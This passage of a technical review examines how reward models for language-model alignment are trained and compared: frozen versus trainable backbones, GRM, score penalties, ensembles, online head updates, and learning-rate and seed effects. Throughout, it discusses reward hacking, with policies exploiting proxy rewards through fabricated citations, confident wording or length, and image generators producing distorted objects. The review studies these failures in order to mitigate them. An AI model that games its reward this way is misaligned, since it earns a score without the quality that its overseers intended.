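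This peak grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. √log M grows very slowly. It rises from 2.5 to 3.6 as M goes from 600 to 300,000, and M would have to reach about 1.2 billion for it to rise by the same amount again.

The exact formula, √log M, is less certain than the slow growth, because log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (99.0%). When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels, the √log M fits fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%.

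They also derive an upper limit on the gain in gold reward over the original policy:

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold rewards among responses, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. If pM is 10 and rewards are normally distributed, even knowing which of those 20 responses is best gains at most about 2.5σ, and a KL divergence above 3 can't raise that limit. Under this theory, the policy's KL divergence should therefore increase only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

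This limit holds however researchers fit the proxy, but the theory assumes that one response's reward gives no information about another's. Pretrained features matter because they let a comparison between two responses inform the score of a third. The theory therefore can't predict what freezing would do, and the experiments don't test it because every proxy was fully trained. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy. They used only best-of-n and reweighting of responses from the original policy, whereas reinforcement learning can find responses that the original policy would almost never write.

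### Why freezing could help or hurt

Freezing the backbone could make exploitation easier because retraining the reward model can't change the frozen features. If a fabricated citation and a real one produce nearly the same hidden state, they get nearly the same score, and the policy can keep fabricating citations throughout training. Labelling these responses and refitting the head wouldn't solve the problem, but a trainable backbone could learn the difference.

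The support for this argument is indirect because none of it comes from optimising a policy. Frozen models have usually been less accurate on ordinary preference pairs, and Fein and colleagues couldn't remove sycophancy by editing the last hidden state.

The opposite argument is that freezing limits overfitting to spurious cues. Suppose the training pairs favor confident wording slightly more often than they should. A trainable backbone can strengthen its representation of confident wording until this cue dominates the score, and a policy can then raise its reward by sounding certain. A head on frozen features can also learn to reward the cue, but it can't change how strongly the backbone represents it.

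Clymer and colleagues' test with reversed lengths supports this argument, because reading a frozen backbone avoided the severe failure seen with LoRA. But the test used only one shift, which was deliberately misleading, and again nobody optimised against the scores.

Yang and colleagues could have tested directly whether freezing the backbone makes a reward model easier to exploit, because they had models with frozen and trainable backbones. They compared the two on accuracy but reported optimisation results only for the trainable ones. Sidahmed and colleagues' experiments don't answer the question either, because they used one fixed reward model per dataset to score all their policies.

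### Restraining the backbone with a text-generation loss

Yang and colleagues' own method, GRM (generalizable reward model), is a compromise between freezing the backbone and leaving it free. Every hidden state may move, but it has to remain useful for generating text. The simplest version, which they recommend, works as follows:

1. Keep the language model's original output layer, and add a reward head that reads the same hidden states.
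2. Score both responses in a pair with the reward head, and compute the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
3. Use the output layer to find π, the probability that the model would write the chosen response, and compute a text-generation loss, −log σ(β log π), with β = 0.1.
4. Combine the two as (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss, with α = 0.01.
5. Update the trainable weights to lower this total. After training, take scores from the reward head alone.

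The restraint is stronger than you might expect from an α of 0.01. For a 200-token response with an average log probability of −1 per token, log π is −200 and the text-generation loss is 20. After weighting by α, this adds 0.2 to the total loss, compared with about 0.69 from the preference loss at the start of training.

GRM doesn't penalise hidden states for moving away from their pretrained values, so they can move a long way if the output layer can still predict the chosen text from them. Yang and colleagues motivate the extra loss by imagining a reward model trained to limit the gains of an adversarial policy, which is itself trained to maximise its score. The derivation requires the reward and the policy to determine each other, but the practical method drops that requirement and gives them separate output layers. The derivation therefore doesn't guarantee that GRM resists exploitation.

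One test of GRM used proxy reward models trained on 20,000 pairs with gold labels, with Gemma-2B-it as the policy. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses, the gold score rose from zero to about 1.5 with the 7-billion-parameter GRM proxy, but only to 0.5 with the ordinary proxy. Beyond a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 responses, the ordinary proxy's gold score stalled or fell even though the score the proxy itself assigned kept rising.

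The ordinary proxies' weaknesses appeared sooner under reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that improves the policy in many small steps. The baselines' gold scores began to fall early in training while their proxy scores rose. With GRM, both scores rose. When Yang and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels, most baselines overoptimised more severely, but GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not decline significantly.

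These are the strongest results for the idea that protecting pretrained features reduces exploitation. But GRM was also more accurate. With 40,000 pairs, it raised the 7B model's RewardBench average from 68.2% to about 78%. A more accurate proxy should select better responses even at low levels of optimisation, so the higher gold score doesn't purely reflect resistance to exploitation. The continued rise under PPO is better evidence of resistance.

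The choice of gold model may also have favoured GRM. The 7B proxies started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the gold model was a Mistral-7B reward model. A proxy that preserves its pretrained features might agree more closely with a gold model built from similar features. GRM also helped the Gemma proxies, where this explanation is less plausible, but its advantage there was smaller.

All the proxies in these experiments used rank-32 LoRA, so the results show the benefit of adding a restraint to an adapter. GRM can also improve accuracy with full fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues used it to train every weight of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, which scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model trained from the same backbone and data. They didn't report optimising a policy against this model.

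The PPO runs also had no penalty for drifting from the original policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes such a penalty as a normal part of PPO for language models. Adding the penalty could reduce the difference between an ordinary proxy and GRM.

### Keeping hidden states from spreading out

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace overoptimisation to the size of the hidden states. A linear head's score is

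r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector and ψ is the angle between the head w and the hidden state h. In their runs, ‖w‖ stayed close to its starting value of 1, so the gaps between scores had to grow mainly through changes in the backbone. The distance between the chosen and rejected hidden states increased during training and varied more from pair to pair.

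On this account, a reward model becomes unreliable when the lengths of its hidden states vary too much. An unfamiliar response can get an extreme score because its hidden state is unusually long, and a policy trained to maximize the score is likely to produce such responses.

As a remedy, Hong, Lee and colleagues add a penalty to the loss for each training batch:

penalty = λ · (average score in the batch)²

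If four responses score 3, 1, 2 and 0, their average is 1.5 and the penalty is 2.25λ. Subtracting 1.5 from every score removes the penalty without changing any gap between scores. Scores of 10 and −10 also average zero and incur no penalty. The penalty therefore limits drift in the average score, although the paper describes it as penalising individual outliers. In the paper's measurements, the penalty made hidden-state lengths vary much less, but the explanation for why it works is incomplete.

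The penalty also improved results on unfamiliar data. Hong, Lee and colleagues used ArmoRM as the gold model and trained proxies on responses from 17 language models, then tested them on new prompts and on responses from four other models. The penalised proxies agreed most closely with the gold rankings in every combination of old and new prompts and responses. On new prompts, an ordinary proxy's rank correlation with the gold model fell from 0.705 to 0.587 when the responses came from new models.

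They then trained a 1.5-billion-weight policy against 3-billion-weight proxies, using RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. In the second half of training, the gold score stagnated with the ordinary proxy but kept rising with the penalised one.

A larger test gave less impressive results. On RM-Bench, which includes pairs with subtle differences, the penalty barely changed the overall accuracy of an 8-billion-weight model (70.2% with it, 70.1% without). It raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 52.1% but lowered it on easy ones from 88.4% to 85.0%. Policies trained against the two models won 9.0% and 8.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot test that corrects for length, a difference too small to mean much. But the policy trained against the penalised model wrote responses 39% shorter, so it may have relied less on length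 to earn reward.

Freezing the backbone would stop training from changing the hidden states' lengths. Scores could still become extreme because the head's weights could grow instead, as they do when a linear head can separate all its training pairs. Pretrained hidden states also differ in length from one text to another. Hong, Lee and colleagues didn't test a frozen backbone, so their results support only the narrower claim that uncontrolled changes in hidden states can make a proxy easier to exploit.

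Effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of hidden states uses, also suggests that ordinary training narrows the features. The ordinary 8B model had an effective rank of 23.3 on training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, while the model trained with the penalty had 33.5 and 33.6. The ordinary model had apparently compressed its training data into fewer directions, which is consistent with overfitting. However, different datasets can have different effective ranks even in an untrained backbone, and the paper doesn't report that baseline.

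### Ensembles with shared and separate backbones

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so a policy has to find a response that most of them overrate. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of separately trained reward models reduced overoptimisation under both best-of-n and PPO. Cautious rules for combining scores, such as using the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, make it harder for one model's error to determine the reward.

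Separate models take a lot of compute and storage, so some builders put several heads on one backbone instead. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trains Gemma-2B-it with a single reward head for 4,125 steps, adds nine more heads, freezes the backbone and trains all ten heads for another 2,060 steps. The heads have 20,480 weights in total. The ensemble takes up 9.3 gigabytes, compared with over 90 for ten separate models.

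The drawback is that heads on a shared frozen backbone have the same blind spots, because none of them can recover what its features lack. Shared features also make the heads' other errors more alike. When m reward models have errors with variance s² and a correlation of ρ between any two, the error of their average has variance

s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

With ten models and a correlation of 0.2, the variance falls to 28% of a single model's. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 82%, and adding more models can't bring it below 80%.

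Ensembles of linear heads are especially limited. Averaging the scores of ten linear heads is the same as averaging their weights, so a single linear head could produce the same scores. With a penalty on the weights, the Bradley-Terry loss for a linear head on fixed features also has only one minimum, and all ten heads will approach it if they train on the same pairs for long enough. Their disagreement may then reflect unfinished training more than real uncertainty. Training each head on a different sample of pairs would make their disagreement a better measure of uncertainty.

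*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that reward models share errors. Ensembles of models from separate pretraining runs generalised better than ensembles of models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Even the separately pretrained models made some of the same mistakes, so neither kind of ensemble eliminated exploitation.

The nearest direct comparison gives a different result. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trained policies with PPO against a single reward model, three separate reward models, and one backbone with three linear heads. The proxies had 1.3 billion weights and the gold model 6.7 billion. The three-headed model reached a gold score similar to that of the three separate models, and both did better than the single one. Sharing a backbone therefore seems to have made little difference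 for these models. However, three separately fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network may share most of their errors, so the comparison doesn't show how the three-headed model would compare with separate models that were pretrained differently. The result also may not apply to frozen backbones, since a shared backbone can still be trained.

LoRA ensembles are a middle option, because each adapter can change the features in its own way. Yang and colleagues' baselines included an ensemble of three LoRA reward models trained with different seeds. It achieved higher gold scores than a single ordinary model, especially when it used the lowest of the three scores, but a single GRM did better. *DMoERM* (2024) trains a LoRA adapter for each of several abilities and learns how to combine their outputs. On role-play, it showed no overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling with about 8,000 responses,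 while other ensemble methods overoptimised to varying degrees. Training adapters on different abilities may make their errors less alike than changing only their seeds does.

Weight averaging also starts with several fine-tuned reward models but merges them into one, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single model. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) introduced the method for reward models in *WARM*. They argue that it keeps what the runs have in common and weakens what each has memorised. This can help only if the runs differ. With linear heads on a frozen backbone, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores.

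Reward models with very different designs can fail to penalize the same flaws. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator against HPS v2 alone, an object detector alone, and both together. The combined reward gave steadier improvements, but the generator still produced distorted objects and duplicated limbs.

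They then tested existing reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with such faults. Aesthetic Score, a small network trained on CLIP features, preferred the clean image in 42% of pairs, HPS v2 in 53%, and ImageReward in 68%. HPS v2 and ImageReward have backbones adapted to human preferences, but the three models also differ in training data and purpose, so their ranking is weak evidence about the effect of freezing.

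A model with no newly trained weights did best. Hong, Kao and colleagues used about 200 example images to tune the wording of a prompt for asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic faults. With the tuned prompt, the model preferred the clean image in 80% of pairs. Adding its score to the combined reward raised the generator's realism rating from 0.48 to 0.58. The pretrained model evidently had information about these faults that the other rewards didn't use, so a reward model's failure to detect a fault doesn't always mean that its backbone lacks the necessary features.

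### Updating the head as the policy changes

A reward model can also become less reliable because the policy changes while the reward model doesn't. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* introduces R2M, which updates a small part of the reward model during policy training and keeps its language-model backbone frozen. The trainable part consists of the reward head and a new cross-attention module that reads the policy's hidden states. At each step, R2M does the following:

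1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and R2M saves its last-layer hidden states.
2. The frozen backbone reads each response and produces its own hidden state.
3. The cross-attention module combines the two sources, and the head turns the result into a reward. The policy's states gain influence as training proceeds.
4. The policy trains on these rewards.
5. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt become a new preference pair, which trains the head and the cross-attention module.

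The score differences within each group of responses tend to shrink as the policy's responses become more alike, so the last step includes an extra loss that widens them.

The paper compares R2M with a fixed reward model, a version that updates only the head, and a reward model trained on more preference pairs before policy training begins. The table gives win rates in percent for policies trained with RLOO. The dialogue win rates are corrected for length.

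| Reward model | Dialogue, Qwen2.5-3B policy | Dialogue, Llama-3-8B policy | Summaries, Pythia-2.8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 21.9 | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Trained further beforehand | 22.8 | 30.5 | 67.3 |
| Head updated during policy training | 23.2 | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| R2M | 24.8 | 34.5 | 81.6 |

Updating the head alone gained 1.3 and 2.6 points on dialogue but lost 8.4 on summaries. The method is circular because the reward model's own scores determine the winning response. If the policy has learned to earn undeserved reward, the update uses the exploiting response as a good example and can strengthen the error.

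R2M uses labels of the same kind, so its advantage probably comes from the policy's hidden states. Replacing those states with random noise lowered the Llama policy's win rate to 25.4%, below the result with a fixed reward model. Leaving the new module untrained lowered the win rate to 24.4%.

These win rates are indirect evidence about exploitation, because the paper doesn't track a gold reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. R2M's policies moved further than ordinary ones and still won more often, which is encouraging. But the dialogue experiments started from Skywork-Reward-V2, which was already a trained reward model, so they don't show that a head on an ordinary pretrained backbone could keep up as the policy changes.

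New labels for the policy's current responses, from people or a stronger model, would avoid the circularity. They would also let a builder check the frozen backbone directly. If a head refitted on those labels still gives high scores to responses that exploit it, the frozen features may not separate those responses from good ones, and the backbone probably needs training.

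## Why do results depend so much on hyperparameters?

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs (passes over the data). Most of them, like freezing, limit how far the backbone moves from its pretrained state. The frozen share that works best at one learning rate can therefore work poorly at another.

Chance also explains some of the disagreement between studies. Many published gaps between methods are only a point or two. Changing the random seed, which sets the head's starting weights and the order of the data, can produce a gap that large even when the methods don't really differ. Picking the best of several settings can do the same.

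### Conflicting reports

Ouyang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate of InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model by up to 50% made little difference, but training for more than one epoch quickly caused overfitting. Their 175-billion-weight reward models could reach a lower validation loss but were less stable in training. Aouad and colleagues found that training worked at learning rates from 0.000002 to 0.00004, a twentyfold range.

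In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on about 5,000 pairs of responses with machine-written critiques attached. They found the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 sensitive to hyperparameters, so they tuned its learning rate separately for each source of critiques.

Model size doesn't explain these differences, because Ouyang and colleagues found their larger model unstable, while Ye and colleagues found their smaller one sensitive. Ye and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 was sensitive because it was small and had no instruction tuning. But they trained their 35-billion-parameter models at only one learning rate, so they didn't measure whether those models were less sensitive.

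The studies also let the weights move by very different amounts. With Adam, a weight can move at most roughly the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The table's figures for InstructGPT and Llama 2 account for the learning rate falling to a tenth of its peak during training.

| Reward model | Peak learning rate | Steps | Sum of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aouad and colleagues' pilot runs, lower rate | 0.000002 | 125 | 0.00025 |
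| Aouad and colleagues' pilot runs, higher rate | 0.00001 | 125 | 0.00125 |
| InstructGPT, 6 billion weights | 0.000009 | 519 | 0.0026 |
| Ye and colleagues' Llama 2, lowest rate | 0.00005 | 155 | 0.0043 |
| Ye and colleagues' Llama 2, highest rate | 0.00016 | 155 | 0.014 |

All three rates that Ye and colleagues tried for Llama 2 were above the range that Aouad and colleagues found workable. Llama 2 may therefore have been sensitive because the rates were high, rather than because the model was small.

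A learning rate that "works" may also be worse than the best one. Aouad and colleagues don't report accuracy at each rate. In pilot runs on 75,000 comparisons, they chose 0.00001 over 0.000002 because it gave a lower loss on 512 validation comparisons. Ye and colleagues had only 195 validation pairs, which is enough to detect a failed run but not to rank good settings, since an accuracy of 65% on that many pairs has a standard error of 3.4 points.

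The best learning rate can also depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues used the rate from their pilots for every training set, with 600 comparisons per step, so their smallest set allowed one training step and their largest 500. Some of the improvement they attribute to more preference data may come from longer training. Repeated passes over the small sets, or a higher rate for them, would have helped separate the two effects.

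### Different ways to limit the same movement

Suppose that training would eventually move a weight from its pretrained value to the value that best fits the data. If the loss is a simple bowl with curvature s, gradient descent at rate η covers this share of the distance in t steps:

share = 1 − (1 − ηs)^t

The builder can instead add a penalty of (λ/2) × (distance from the pretrained value)² and train until nothing changes. The weight then stops at

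share = s / (s + λ)

With a curvature of 1, ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1 move a weight 65% of the way from its pretrained value to its optimum. Five steps at 0.2 move it 67% of the way, and a penalty on leaving the pretrained value with λ = 0.54 also gives 65%. A frozen weight doesn't move at all. A low learning rate, a short run or a penalty therefore acts like partial freezing spread over all the weights.

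The largest published sweep of reward models fits this account. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models with different backbones, data, learning rates and numbers of epochs. In most categories of their benchmark, the model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The table shows nine runs from the same 8-billion-weight backbone, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on the same 270,000 preference pairs. The third column is the learning rate multiplied by the number of epochs.

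| Learning rate | Epochs | Rate × epochs, in millionths | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1 | 1 | 57.2 |
| 0.000001 | 2 | 2 | 60.1 |
| 0.000001 | 3 | 3 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 1 | 3 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 2 | 6 | 63.5 |
| 0.000003 | 3 | 9 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 1 | 20 | 55.6 |
| 0.00002 | 2 | 40 | 52.9 |
| 0.00002 | 3 | 60 | 49.8 |

Scores rise until the product of the learning rate and the number of epochs reaches 6, and then fall. Three epochs at the lowest rate gave the same score as one epoch at three times that rate. The exact match is partly luck, since the number of prompts in each category implies a standard error of about 1.3 points for each average, but the overall differences in score are much larger than that. A second epoch raised scores by about 3 points at the two lower rates and lowered them by 2.7 points at the highest, so advice about the number of epochs is of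 little use without a learning rate. The highest rate is within Aouad and colleagues' workable range, yet after one epoch it scored 4.4 points below the middle rate.

These differences mattered less when Malik and colleagues used the reward models to train policies with PPO. They compared a reward model trained for three epochs at the highest rate, which scored 49.8, with one trained for a single epoch at the middle rate, which scored 60.0. The resulting policies averaged 60.2 and 59.5 on nine tasks, up from 54.1 before PPO. These averages are for each reward model's best policy checkpoint over several PPO settings, which may hide some differences. In best-of-16 sampling, the reward model trained at the highest rate did clearly worse (48.0 against 53.6).

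Studies can also appear to disagree about the effect of extra epochs because they use different measures. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of response length in RLHF, trained some reward models for five epochs and found no significant drop in accuracy on held-out pairs. Ouyang and colleagues based their warning about extra epochs on validation loss. Suppose a model orders 70% of pairs correctly, with a score gap of 1 on every pair. Its average loss is 0.61. If further training widens every gap to 3, accuracy stays at 70%, but the loss rises to 0.95, above the 0.69 from guessing. The same growth in overconfidence may therefore have occurred in both studies.

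### How the learning rate changes the case for freezing

An invented example shows how the best choice of frozen layers can depend on the learning rate. Suppose that the upper layers need to move 2 units from their pretrained values to reach the ideal setting, and the lower layers need to move 1. Because the training data are noisy, the setting that fits them best typically misses the ideal one by 1 unit in the upper layers and 2 in the lower. If training covers a share c of the distance to the best-fitting setting, the expected squared error for each group of layers is

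(1 − c)² · distance² + c² · noise²

The first term is the error from moving too little, and the second is the error from fitting noise. The table shows the sum of the errors from both groups.

| Share of distance covered | All layers trained | Lower layers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (low rate) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 50% (medium rate) | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 80% (high rate) | 3.4 | 1.8 |

Testing only the low rate would suggest that freezing makes the model slightly worse, while testing only the high rate would suggest that it cuts the error almost in half. When each method uses its own best rate, the error is 1.8 with freezing and 2.5 without it. Covering 80% of the distance in the upper layers and 20% in the lower ones reduces the error further, to 1.6, so a lower learning rate for the lower layers can be a good alternative to freezing them.

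ImageReward chose its frozen share of 70% together with its learning rate and batch size, so a builder who changes either of those has little reason to expect 70% to remain the best share.

### Why LoRA needs its own learning rate

LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and a rough calculation shows why. The matrix B starts at zero, so the first Adam step changes each of its entries by about the learning rate and leaves A unchanged. The adapted layer then changes by (α/r)BA. If the rank is 16, the entries of A have a typical size of 0.02 and α/r is 2, each entry of the layer's weight matrix changes by about

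2 × √16 × 0.02 = 0.16 times the learning rate

Full fine-tuning would change it by the whole learning rate, about six times as much. This ratio depends on the rank, the scaling and A's starting values, so no single multiple suits every LoRA set-up.

The best evidence of how much hyperparameters matter comes from Alderete and colleagues' safety classifiers. At the conventional learning rates, 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 2.1 points on the encoder. The 90% confidence interval for that gap, 1.17 to 2.95 points, included their two-point margin, so the test was inconclusive. Ten of LoRA's 15 runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run, so a few bad seeds don't explain its deficit.

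They then tried six learning rates for each method, with five seeds per rate, and scored the models on separate validation prompts. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

| Multiple of conventional rate | LoRA rate | LoRA accuracy | Full fine-tuning rate | Full fine-tuning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.000025 | 86.3 (1.0) | 0.0000025 | 85.9 (0.6) |
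| 1/4 | 0.00005 | 86.9 (0.8) | 0.000005 | 86.8 (0.4) |
| 1/2 | 0.0001 | 86.2 (0.8) | 0.00001 | 86.8 (0.4) |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 83.6 (1.6) | 0.00002 | 86.6 (0.6) |
| 2.5 | 0.0005 | 80.5 (1.1) | 0.00005 | 84.8 (0.7) |
| 5 | 0.001 | 68.0 (11.8) | 0.0001 | 83.2 (1.4) |

Both methods did best at a quarter of the conventional learning rate, but LoRA improved much more with the change. This is why its deficit disappeared when Alderete and colleagues repeated the original test at these rates. LoRA's spread across seeds also fell by two thirds, so a large spread can be a sign that the learning rate is too high.

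In the same table, which method scores higher depends on the learning rates being compared. At the conventional rates, full fine-tuning leads by 3.0 points. If both methods use 0.00005, LoRA leads by 2.1 points, and if both use 0.0001, it leads by 3.0. Using one rate for every method favours whichever method that rate suits, so it is not a fair control.

The search kept the conventional tenfold ratio between the two rates, but this is weak evidence for a general rule because full fine-tuning performed almost equally well at rates from 0.000005 to 0.00002. A ratio of 2.5 would fit the results nearly as well as 10. Alderete and colleagues scaled their adapters by α/√r, which came to 16, instead of the more common α/r, which would have been 4. By the rough calculation above, LoRA's first step at its conventional rate changed the weights about 13 times as much as full fine-tuning's did, which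 may be why that rate was too high.

Tuning also reduced the benefit of giving reasons under LoRA, from 4.0 points to 2.3, because retraining the verdict-only model at half the learning rate improved it by 1.67 points. The model that gives reasons was not retuned, so the benefit when both are well tuned is unknown.

Poor tuning may also have produced many of the claimed improvements on LoRA. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. They tuned ordinary LoRA and nine variants on mathematics, commonsense reasoning, code and instruction following, using backbones with 0.6 to 13 billion weights. The best results of all ten methods were within 1–2% of one another. In one comparison on Qwen3-0.6B, they were within 0.84 points, although the best learning rates for two of the methods differed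 tenfold.

DoRA was one of the nine variants, and its original paper reported a 37.2% gain on commonsense reasoning. Lee and colleagues trained models to generate answers, not to score them, but their results are a reason to doubt that DoRA itself improved Pan's small reasoning reward models.

Lee and colleagues attribute part of the difference in best learning rates to the curvature of the loss. Gradient descent overshoots if its steps are too large for the most sharply curved direction, so the best learning rate tends to be lower when the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is higher. Freezing weights removes rows and columns from this matrix, which can't raise its largest eigenvalue. With plain gradient descent, a partly frozen model can therefore start training at a learning rate at least as high as when all weights are trained, without overshooting. This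 is only a rough guide for Adam, which rescales its steps, but it is another reason to tune the learning rate separately for each share of frozen weights.

### How large a gap can chance produce?

On Xu and colleagues' 6,399 test pairs, ImageReward's accuracy of 65% would have a standard error of 0.6 points if the pairs were independent. But the pairs come from only 466 prompts, about 14 per prompt, and a model that misjudges one image will often get several pairs wrong. If there are m pairs per prompt and the results for any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). A correlation of 0.1 would raise it to 0.9 points. If the model got either all or none of each prompt's pairs right, it would be 2.2 points.

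When a setting is chosen because it has the highest measured accuracy, that measurement tends to overstate its true accuracy. Suppose that k settings are equally accurate and their measured accuracies have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error s. On average, the highest measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by E × s, where E is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution.

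| Settings tried | E | Bias if s = 0.6 points | Bias if s = 0.9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

With 20 equally good settings, the highest-scoring one would appear 1.1 points better than it is, even if the test pairs were independent. In practice, all the settings are tested on the same pairs, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two settings' errors is 0.5, the bias falls to 0.8 points. Differences between training runs increase it again. ImageReward's published accuracy doesn't have this bias, because Xu and colleagues chose their settings on separate validation data.

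Alderete and colleagues nearly made this mistake. In an earlier search, they compared five LoRA rates on the test set, and the best beat the original rate by 1.34 points. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.99 points, so an average over five seeds had a standard error of 0.89. Picking the best of five equally good rates would therefore gain 1.16 × 0.89 = 1.03 points by chance, on average. For this reason, they switched to selecting the rate on validation data.

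Other projects have also chosen models or settings using the benchmark on which they report results. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports the result with the highest overall RewardBench score. For a reward model that rates five attributes, it also used RewardBench to choose each attribute's weight from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which allows 21⁵, or about 4.1 million, combinations. Many of these rank responses almost identically, so the effective number of tries is far smaller, but the resulting score still doesn't measure performance on unseen data.

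Malik and colleagues similarly list the best model for each combination of backbone and training data, selected across hyperparameters and seeds. They cite the eight of these 18 models that were trained for two epochs as evidence that a second epoch can help. If they had tried one and two epochs equally often and the choice made no difference, we would expect about nine to have been trained for two epochs.

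Picking the best run can also favour freezing, because freezing adds another setting to search. If a builder tests full fine-tuning at three learning rates, and partial freezing at the same three rates with seven frozen shares each, partial freezing gets 21 chances at a high score and full fine-tuning gets three. If each score has a standard error of 0.6 points and the errors are independent, the best partial-freezing score would be about 0.6 points higher on average even if freezing made no difference.

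Few studies have trained enough copies of the same reward model to measure the effect of the seed. Yao and colleagues averaged up to five runs. Most of Malik and colleagues' 120 models differ in more than the seed, but their published results include two configurations trained twice. One scored 60.0 and 59.1, and the other scored 72.9 and 71.9, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Two pairs of runs are too few for a reliable estimate, and the spread may be larger at a poorly chosen learning rate, as it was for Alderete and colleagues' LoRA models.

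Single runs are therefore weak evidence for choosing between methods. Alderete and colleagues cite simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) in which comparing one run per method gave a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones.

### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test of how much to freeze would use the same backbone, preference pairs and type of reward head for every option. It could work as follows:

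1. Split the data by prompt into training, validation and test sets, and check for duplicates. Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 test examples in a public safety dataset shared a prompt with the training data, and 34 of those had a different label there.
2. Give every option the same number of trial runs, such as 15. Head-only training, LoRA and full fine-tuning could each use them for five learning rates with three seeds per rate. Partial freezing has to fit its search over frozen shares into the same 15.
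3. Let each option have its own learning rate and stopping point. If the best rate is at the edge of the range, extend the range for that option and give the others the same number of extra runs.
4. Choose each option's settings by its average validation result across seeds. Use pairwise accuracy if the final comparison will use it, because validation loss may favour a different stopping point.
5. Train the chosen settings again with new seeds, and score them once on the test set.
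6. Report the differences with confidence intervals that account for both seeds and prompts. To claim that two options are equivalent, set a margin in advance and check that the whole interval falls inside it. A difference that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the test was too small.

The number of final runs depends on the smallest difference that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, each option needs about

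2 × (2.8 × σ/δ)² runs

where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. Detecting a one-point difference takes eight runs per option if σ is 0.7 and 63 if it is 2.0. Finding a stable learning rate first can therefore save many runs.

More seeds can't make up for a small test set. If two models disagree on a fifth of the test pairs, the standard error of the gap in their accuracy is √(0.2/N) for N independent pairs. Detecting a one-point gap then takes about 16,000 pairs. RewardBench has 2,985, enough to detect a gap of about 2.3 points if the pairs are independent. Pairs that share a prompt provide less information than independent ones.

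Each of the four options gets 15 trial runs and eight final runs, so the whole comparison takes 92 training runs. This is fewer than the 120 reward models Malik and colleagues trained, and the head-only runs can reuse saved hidden states.
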